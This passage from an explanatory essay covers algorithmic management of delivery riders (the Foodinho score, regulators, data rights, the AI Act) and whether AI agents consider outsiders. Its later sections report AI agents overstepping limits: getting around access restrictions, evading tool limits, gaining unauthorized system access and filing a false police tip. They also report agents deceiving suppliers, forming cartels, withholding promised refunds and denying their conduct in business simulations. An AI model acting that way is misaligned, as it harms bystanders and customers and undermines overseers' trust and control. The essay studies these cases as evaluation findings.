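*C* depended on how many orders the rider had delivered over the last 28 days of using the app, *N* on turning up for booked shifts, *R* on customers' ratings, and *H* on working in the busiest hours, usually dinnertime on Saturday and Sunday. Each part ran from 0 to 5. A rider who scored 5 on every other part but never worked those weekend dinners would score 4.15 overall.

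The software also rescaled each part of the score to fit the riders in that city. If their values ran from 4 to 5, it stretched them to run from 0 to 5. A rider with a customer rating of 4.8 would then get 4 points for it, and one with 4.6 would get 3. Because ratings counted for 33% of the total score, that 0.2 difference in rating would become a 0.33 difference in the total. Riders who knew only the 33% weight couldn't have worked this out.

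The inspection also contradicted several of the company's statements. Foodinho said riders could book shifts freely, but its own figures showed fully booked shifts every day in Rome and Milan, so riders with low scores missed out. It said it never closed riders' accounts for turning down orders, but staff had entered "reassignments", the company's term for turned-down orders, as a reason for closing accounts.

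Foodinho submitted an expert report as evidence that people, not software, decided whose accounts to close. The authority checked the database search behind the report and found that the experts had looked only for records containing a staff member's email address, which left out any account the software might have closed by itself. The report also listed 3,768 closures in a little under ten months, while inspectors found 6,369 in all of 2022, almost 40% more per day. Foodinho also blocked accounts 53,861 times that year.

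Inspectors found a second rating, left over from an older version of the app, that gave every Italian rider 4.5. Nobody could have discovered this by asking Foodinho for an explanation, because the company hadn't known the rating existed.

### What the authority ordered and what changed

In November 2024 the authority fined Foodinho €5 million, or about €137 for each of its 36,545 active riders. The company could settle by promptly paying half the fine. The authority also banned the company from using facial recognition to check riders' identities, and ordered it to let staff override the software and test the results for errors. It again told Foodinho to prevent discriminatory use of customers' feedback, and to check for this again whenever it changed how feedback affected the score.

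None of these orders set a weight. However, the authority also told Foodinho to stop giving less work to riders who declined deliveries, as Italian law requires, and it considered all four parts of the score to reduce those riders' work. Fully complying might therefore mean replacing the formula. A year earlier, a court in Palermo had ruled that every part of the score except customers' ratings was discriminatory, and had ordered Foodinho to draw up a plan to remove the effects.

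But Foodinho had received similar orders in 2021, and the authority found that the company had not significantly changed how it handled riders' data since then. Foodinho was still challenging the first decision in court and argued that the second investigation merely repeated it. In early 2024 it deleted the unused rating and removed "bad rating" and "many reassignments" from the system's list of reasons for closing accounts. These changes corrected some data and may have prevented some unfair decisions, but the excellence score stayed. After the second order, Foodinho said the required changes were technically complex and got another 90 days to make them, according to the University of Padua's Centro Diritti Umani.

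Glovo has been under judicial control since February 2026 over pay rates that prosecutors in Milan consider too low for a decent life. In August it offered its roughly 40,000 Italian riders €14 an hour instead of €10. Prosecutors objected that an algorithm would decide how much of a rider's time counted toward pay, and would leave out an average of three hours in every ten (Vinciguerra, *Glovo, la Procura di Milano contro l'algoritmo*, 2026). If they are right, a rider would earn €98 for ten hours of work, less than the €100 they would earn if every hour were paid at €10. Prosecutors asked the judge to reject the plan (Il Post, *Il piano di Glovo per uscire dal controllo giudiziario non convince la*, 2026).

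In a case brought by a dismissed rider, a Turin court ruled that waiting time was paid work and ordered Glovo to reinstate the rider, according to QuiFinanza's *Glovo, una sentenza stabilisce che l'attesa va retribuita* (2026). If other courts rule the same way, platforms will have a reason to reduce waiting even if nobody reviews their formulas.

### Pooling workers' records

Workers can also investigate for themselves. Under the GDPR, anyone can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds on them, and the company normally has a month to reply. People subject to fully automated decisions can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

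One driver's file covers only data and decisions about that driver. To study outcomes, workers have to combine their files, as 258 British Uber drivers did for the Oxford audit. Pooled files can sometimes reveal part of the objective too. Suppose two Florence riders had identical scores on every part of the excellence score except busy hours, where one had 5 and the other had 0. If their totals differed by 0.85, an analyst could work out that busy hours had a weight of 17%.

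The Platform Work Directive should make this easier. Workers will be able to have their data, including ratings, sent directly to someone else for free. Platforms must also give workers a way to contact one another privately, and must not monitor what they write.

Firms can withhold information that would reveal too much about other people. Foodinho's riders could see how many good and bad ratings they had, but not which customers or orders the ratings came from. This protects customers, but it also prevents a rider from showing that a complaint was really about a slow restaurant.

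Firms can also claim trade secrecy. When the Palermo court ordered Foodinho in 2023 to tell unions about its automated systems, it exempted anything covered by commercial or industrial secrecy. In 2025, in a case about an Austrian credit check, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company can't settle such a claim itself and must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest against the individual's. The Platform Work Directive also lets courts order platforms to produce confidential evidence. Secrecy is therefore less of an obstacle to a judge than to a union that wants to compare two platforms' formulas.

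A file also contains only what the company recorded and kept, so the Oxford audit lacked some of Uber's earlier take rates. A driver's own data won't show which trips the software offered to other drivers, or how heavily it weighted the platform's income.

### Safety law and the AI Act

The Australian state of New South Wales passed a law in February 2026 that brings software under its work safety rules. A business must ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that allocating work through a digital system doesn't endanger workers' health or safety. It must also consider whether the system creates unreasonable workloads, performance targets or monitoring. The law covers ordinary software as well as AI and isn't limited to platforms, so it could apply to a hospital's rosters or a warehouse's picking rates. Union officials who suspect a breach can require the business to help them inspect the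 system. Business groups opposed this power, partly because they feared it would expose confidential information.

A safety duty can apply to the optimizer's objective itself, because a target that injures people is a breach even if the software applies it accurately and equally to everyone. But someone still has to prove that the target is dangerous. Washington State had Amazon's own research on injuries and still failed to convince a judge that the pace of work was hazardous.

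The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if employers use it to hire, promote or dismiss people, to monitor their performance, or to allocate tasks based on their behavior or personal traits. Employers will have to inform workers before using such a system and assign trained people to oversee it. Developers will have to document what the system is designed to optimize for and give the document to regulators on request. These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027.

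The Act may miss many optimizers. A score like Foodinho's ranks riders by their behavior, but software that sends an order to the nearest rider may not take their behavior into account. European Commission guidelines also exclude some traditional mathematical optimization from the definition of AI, so a rostering program might fall outside the Act altogether if staff enter every rule and penalty by hand.

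| | Data | Individual decisions | Outcomes across people | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access requests | A person's own records | The logic of automated decisions | Only if people pool their records | In outline at most |
| Platform Work Directive | What data the system uses, with some uses banned | Explanation and human review | Average hours and income, and an evaluation every two years | Main parameters and their relative importance |
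| New South Wales safety law | If relevant to a suspected breach | If relevant to a suspected breach | Risks to workers' health and safety | Where it endangers workers |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Quality of the data used in development | Explanation of some decisions | Monitoring by developers and employers | A document for regulators |

### Slow reviews and changing software

The authority reached its second decision 23 months after inspectors first visited Foodinho. With the extension, the company had until mid-2025 to finish checking its systems' accuracy, more than two and a half years after that visit. A platform can change its weights in an afternoon. If it did so once a month, it would use 24 versions between the evaluations that the directive requires every two years. The authority's order to repeat the feedback check after each relevant change deals with this better than a fixed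 schedule. Weights can also differ by city, so an auditor who had examined the ones used in Florence would still know little about those used in Milan.

Few people can do this work. Checking the expert report on Foodinho meant reading a database query and noticing what it excluded, and most labor inspectors and union officials aren't trained to do that. The directive helps by letting workers' representatives bring in an expert, and the platform pays if it has more than 250 workers in the country. Investigators can also share results. In EDRi's *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights*, campaigners invite groups in other countries where Glovo operates to use the Italian decision without repeating the investigation. Sharing works best where the software is the same. Glovo supplies one platform to its whole group but doesn't use every feature in every country.

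### People with no file to request

These employment rules do little for people who neither work for the firm nor buy from it. A resident of Leonia who doesn't use Waze may learn nothing about the traffic outside by asking for personal data, because the app may hold none. The Platform Work Directive gives rights to workers and their representatives. A pedestrian hit by a hurrying courier could sue the courier or the platform, but couldn't ask for the parameters behind the delivery deadline or take part in the evaluation.

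Under New South Wales safety law, a business's general duties protect its workers and other people whom its work might endanger, including pedestrians. But a union can inspect only for suspected breaches that affect workers it is entitled to represent, and pedestrians have no similar right. They have to rely on the state's inspectors unless the same hazard also endangers couriers. A deadline that makes riders run red lights will often endanger both groups, but a route that sends vans past bedroom windows at dawn disturbs residents without endangering couriers.

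### Has a review ever changed an objective?

There is little evidence that outside review has changed what a firm's software optimizes. In the Foodinho case, which is among the most thoroughly documented, the score remained in use for years after the first order. A court in Bologna ruled in December 2020 that Deliveroo's ranking of riders was discriminatory because it treated riders who missed a shift through illness or a strike the same as those who missed one without a reason. Deliveroo had already stopped using the ranking. The lawsuit may have contributed to that, but the timing doesn't prove it.

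The American transplant network quickly corrected the blood type scale in its lung score. It measured the outcomes itself, controlled the formula, and had no profits to lose by correcting it. A data protection authority can also measure outcomes, but it then has to persuade or compel a company that may benefit from the existing formula and can spend years appealing.

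## Do AI agents working for a firm consider outsiders?

Ordinary optimizing software applies whatever formula it has, so a regulator has to push the firm to change a harmful one. An AI agent might behave differently. An *agent* here is a language model that follows instructions in ordinary language by taking actions such as sending emails, placing orders or changing bookings.

Suppose the airline with the held flight let an agent decide whether to keep waiting and told it to keep tonight's costs down. One of the 12 connecting passengers has written that she is traveling to her father's funeral. A conventional optimizer has no variable for funerals, so her message can't affect the result. An agent can read it, and was trained on a great deal of writing about what funerals mean to people. It could hold the plane, ask a manager, or let the flight leave anyway.

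Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought AI systems would need to consult norms that nobody had written into their objectives, and language models can now recognize many of those norms. Whether an agent acts on them depends on both the operator, the company that writes its instructions, and the *developer*, the company that trained the model and so already shaped how it responds to instructions.

Agents may also be more obedient than people. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which people could earn more by having another person or a machine misreport results for them. When told to cheat outright, language models complied far more often than human agents did. Task-specific warnings reduced the cheating but usually didn't eliminate it. Newer models may behave differently, but a firm that replaces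 a reluctant employee with an agent could unknowingly lose the safeguard that the employee's reluctance provided.

### Rules for operators, users and everyone else

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for their models. Anthropic released a constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. According to Lawfare, the values in it take precedence over any other instructions. The constitution identifies three "principals" whose instructions Claude should weigh. The Decoder lists them as Anthropic, the operators who build products with Claude, and those products' users. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which calls operators "developers".

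Under either set of rules, an airline can limit its agent to rebooking and tell it to discuss nothing else. But under Anthropic's constitution, whatever the operator says, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere, and it shouldn't deceive them in ways that damage their interests. If the airline forbids its agent to discuss compensation and a passenger entitled to €250 asks about it, the agent should say that it can't help with compensation, and it shouldn't claim that the airline owes nothing. A passenger who doesn't know to ask may still never learn that the airline owes them money.

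OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives operators' instructions more authority than users'. It allows operators "broad latitude", arguing that those who restrict their users too much will be less competitive. But a firm's own interest is weak protection for customers who can't go elsewhere, such as passengers on a route with only one airline. Operators can't override OpenAI's most basic rules, which include avoiding illegal acts and direct physical harm, and OpenAI says it won't allow its models to be used for manipulation. However, it promises easy access to safety-critical information only in its own products, such as ChatGPT, and encourages other firms to provide the same.

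OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it organized the new version around five values. One is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

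The two companies expect somewhat different things of a model when its work affects outsiders. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should weigh harm to third parties against the benefits of a task, considering how likely, severe and widespread the harm would be. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing that side's interests. The constitution's few absolute prohibitions cover extreme cases, such as helping to build weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Claude has to use its judgment about harms such as traffic, noise and missed connections, so these are soft constraints, and the constitution gives no specific weight for them.

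OpenAI asks its models to be more deferential. In March 2026 it wrote that benefiting humanity is its goal as a company, but that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. The October revision also moved a rule about controlling side effects from the highest level of authority to the user level, where explicit instructions can override it. Mowshowitz regrets this change, though it may make little difference in practice. Under the rules, a parcel company could probably tell its agent to ignore noise on residential streets if the noise was legal.

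Outsiders can't give the agent instructions. If a resident emails the parcel company's agent asking it to keep vans off her street, her request has no authority in OpenAI's ranking. That is sensible, because otherwise a competitor could misdirect the vans by email. But her message can therefore change the route only if the agent or the company already gives some weight to her interests.

There is a good argument for OpenAI's restraint. A model that thousands of firms use would have enormous power if it decided for itself what each firm owed to everybody else, and nobody elected it or its developer. It could also be wrong, since an agent that held the flight for the grieving passenger might not know that someone already on board was going to a funeral too. Asking a manager avoids much of this problem if one is available before the plane has to leave.

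Published rules also don't guarantee that models will follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' own rules and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. The tests used written prompts and had other models judge the answers, so they provide little evidence of how an agent behaves when obeying the rules costs money.

### A vending machine run for profit

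Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, gives agents a business to run. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version of its main test. An agent runs a simulated vending machine for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers, some of whom try to exploit it. The agent's score is the average of five runs. In another version, agents with machines at the same location compete and can email one another.

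In February 2026, Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 4.6 with the instruction to do whatever it takes to have the largest possible bank balance after one year. Refunds and promises therefore affected its score only if they changed that balance. Claude promised a refund to a customer who had bought an expired candy bar, then decided not to pay it. Futurism reported that Claude also organized a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It directed competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it several simulated months later.

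Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, from June 2026, reports that the later Claude Opus 4.8 largely stopped using such tactics, but that they returned in Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so it could dictate the competitor's prices. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

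*AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, August 2026) describes a contest between Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. According to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, more than either competitor, and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

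The number of broken agreements is a poor measure of harm to outsiders, because some of the agreements would have harmed customers. Suppose two sellers have machines side by side and pay $1 for each bottle of water. At a price of $2, customers buy 100 bottles a day, half from each machine, and each seller makes $50. If the sellers agree to charge $3, customers buy only 80 bottles and each seller makes $80. The customers who still buy water pay $80 more in total, and others go without. If one seller then secretly cuts its price to $2.90 and attracts almost everyone, it makes about $152. The other seller loses nearly all its sales, but customers are slightly better off than under the agreement, and would be better off still if the sellers kept undercutting each other. The unpaid refunds, by contrast, simply took money from customers.

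The false quotes to suppliers are also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's rule about honesty in negotiations. The instruction to do "whatever it takes" may explain some of this conduct. It goes further than most firms would put in writing, and an agent told to pay every valid refund might have paid them. The models also knew they were in a simulation, so they may have treated the exercise as a game with no real customers. A real vending company would also face lawsuits and bad reviews, which would make some of this conduct unprofitable.

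But a model can be wrong about what is real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Its instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. OpenAI's revised Spec says its models should treat the side effects of their actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when a task looks like a test.

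Commercial pressure could also work against outsiders. A firm that chose its agent by final balance would have picked Opus 5, and the balance wouldn't have shown how much of the money came from withheld refunds. If enough customers chose that way, developers would have a reason to train models to score well and less reason to train them to keep their promises. Andon Labs counteracts this a little by reporting the models' conduct along with their scores, but this only helps if firms care about the conduct.

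### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Some outsiders have already borne costs from the testing of agents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of action that Claude took on real websites and systems:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form when it shouldn't have
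- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on the tool it used to fetch web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the United States. According to a summary by the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR (2026), the cases described in detail arose during ordinary work such as web searches, data collection and filling in forms. In most cases, Claude couldn't finish a task as instructed and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping, a pattern Anthropic calls persistence.

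One of the forms was on a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip there, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police system marked it as spam. A more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person.

The police weren't Anthropic's customers, and nobody had asked them if they wanted to take part in a test. Anthropic was both developer and operator, so it would get any benefit from the evaluation. Until Anthropic came forward, the tip could do it little harm, because the police couldn't tell from a spam message that an AI company was responsible. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

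Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the October cases as minimal and considers them much less serious than the earlier security incidents. After finding the earlier incidents, it searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe, although it used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged in the first stage. Problems were more common in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, where Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute was testing the model's hacking abilities with the usual safeguards off and had deliberately given it internet access, so that rate doesn't apply to an agent that books flights.

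Anthropic responded to the October cases by turning off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring. This shifts the burden from bystanders to Anthropic, which has to use less realistic tests. Anthropic also thinks some of the failures might not have happened if the tasks had clearly stated which sites and actions were allowed, but it acknowledges that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day. For example, an airline that tells its agent to "get these passengers home" probably won't list every website the agent mustn't use.

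### Adding other people's prospects to the reward

Written rules leave the weight on outsiders' interests vague. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, propose putting a number on it. Their method applies to *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. While the agent works, it receives its ordinary reward *r*, multiplied by a weight α₁. In the final step, it receives

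α₁*r* + γα₂ Σ *P*(*V*) *V*(*s*),

where *s* is the state in which the agent leaves the world. *V*(*s*) is the total reward that somebody else can expect to collect from then on. The agent may not know what that person wants, so it considers several possibilities for *V* and multiplies each by its probability, *P*(*V*). The weight α₂ sets how much the other person's prospects count, and γ is a number, usually slightly below 1, that makes later rewards count a little less.

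Suppose a delivery robot can finish its job by stopping on a wheelchair ramp, for a reward of 10, or by driving on to a parking space, for a reward of 9. The next visitor to the building has a 20% chance of needing the ramp, and getting in is worth 10 to any visitor. The visitor's expected reward is therefore 8 if the robot blocks the ramp and 10 if it parks in the space. With α₁ and γ both set to 1, blocking the ramp scores 10 + 8α₂ and parking scores 9 + 10α₂, so the robot parks when α₂ is above 0.5.

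The paper also includes a more cautious version that uses the worst case instead of the average. A blocked ramp then counts as 0, because the visitor might need it, and the robot parks when α₂ is above 0.1. When there are several other people, each can have a separate weight. In the paper's experiments in small grid worlds, changing the weights makes agents more selfish or more considerate.

An advantage of the method is that the designer doesn't have to list every harm in advance. No rule about ramps is needed, because blocking one lowers what somebody else can achieve. But the agent still needs a good estimate of what other people want. If robots have blocked the ramp for months, wheelchair users may have stopped coming, and an agent that learned from recent visitors might put the probability at 5%. The robot would then park elsewhere only if α₂ was above 2.

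The formula also measures other people's prospects only at the end of the task. It would not penalize a robot that forced pedestrians into the road on its way but left the sidewalk clear, as long as the pedestrians came to no lasting harm. It would penalize a van only slightly for waking the people on a street at dawn.

The agent's designer chooses both α₂, the weight on other people's rewards, and the scale for those rewards. If a law required a weight of 1, a delivery company could score another person's entry into the building as 1 instead of 10. Its robot would then block the ramp at any weight below 5, including the required 1.

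Developers could train the language models behind these agents to give outsiders' interests a certain weight, so that every operator started with the same one. If operators could change the weight through their instructions, the delivery company could set it to zero. If they couldn't, outsiders would have more protection, but an AI company would be deciding how much a wheelchair user's access counts against a delivery company's time, without either of them having a say.
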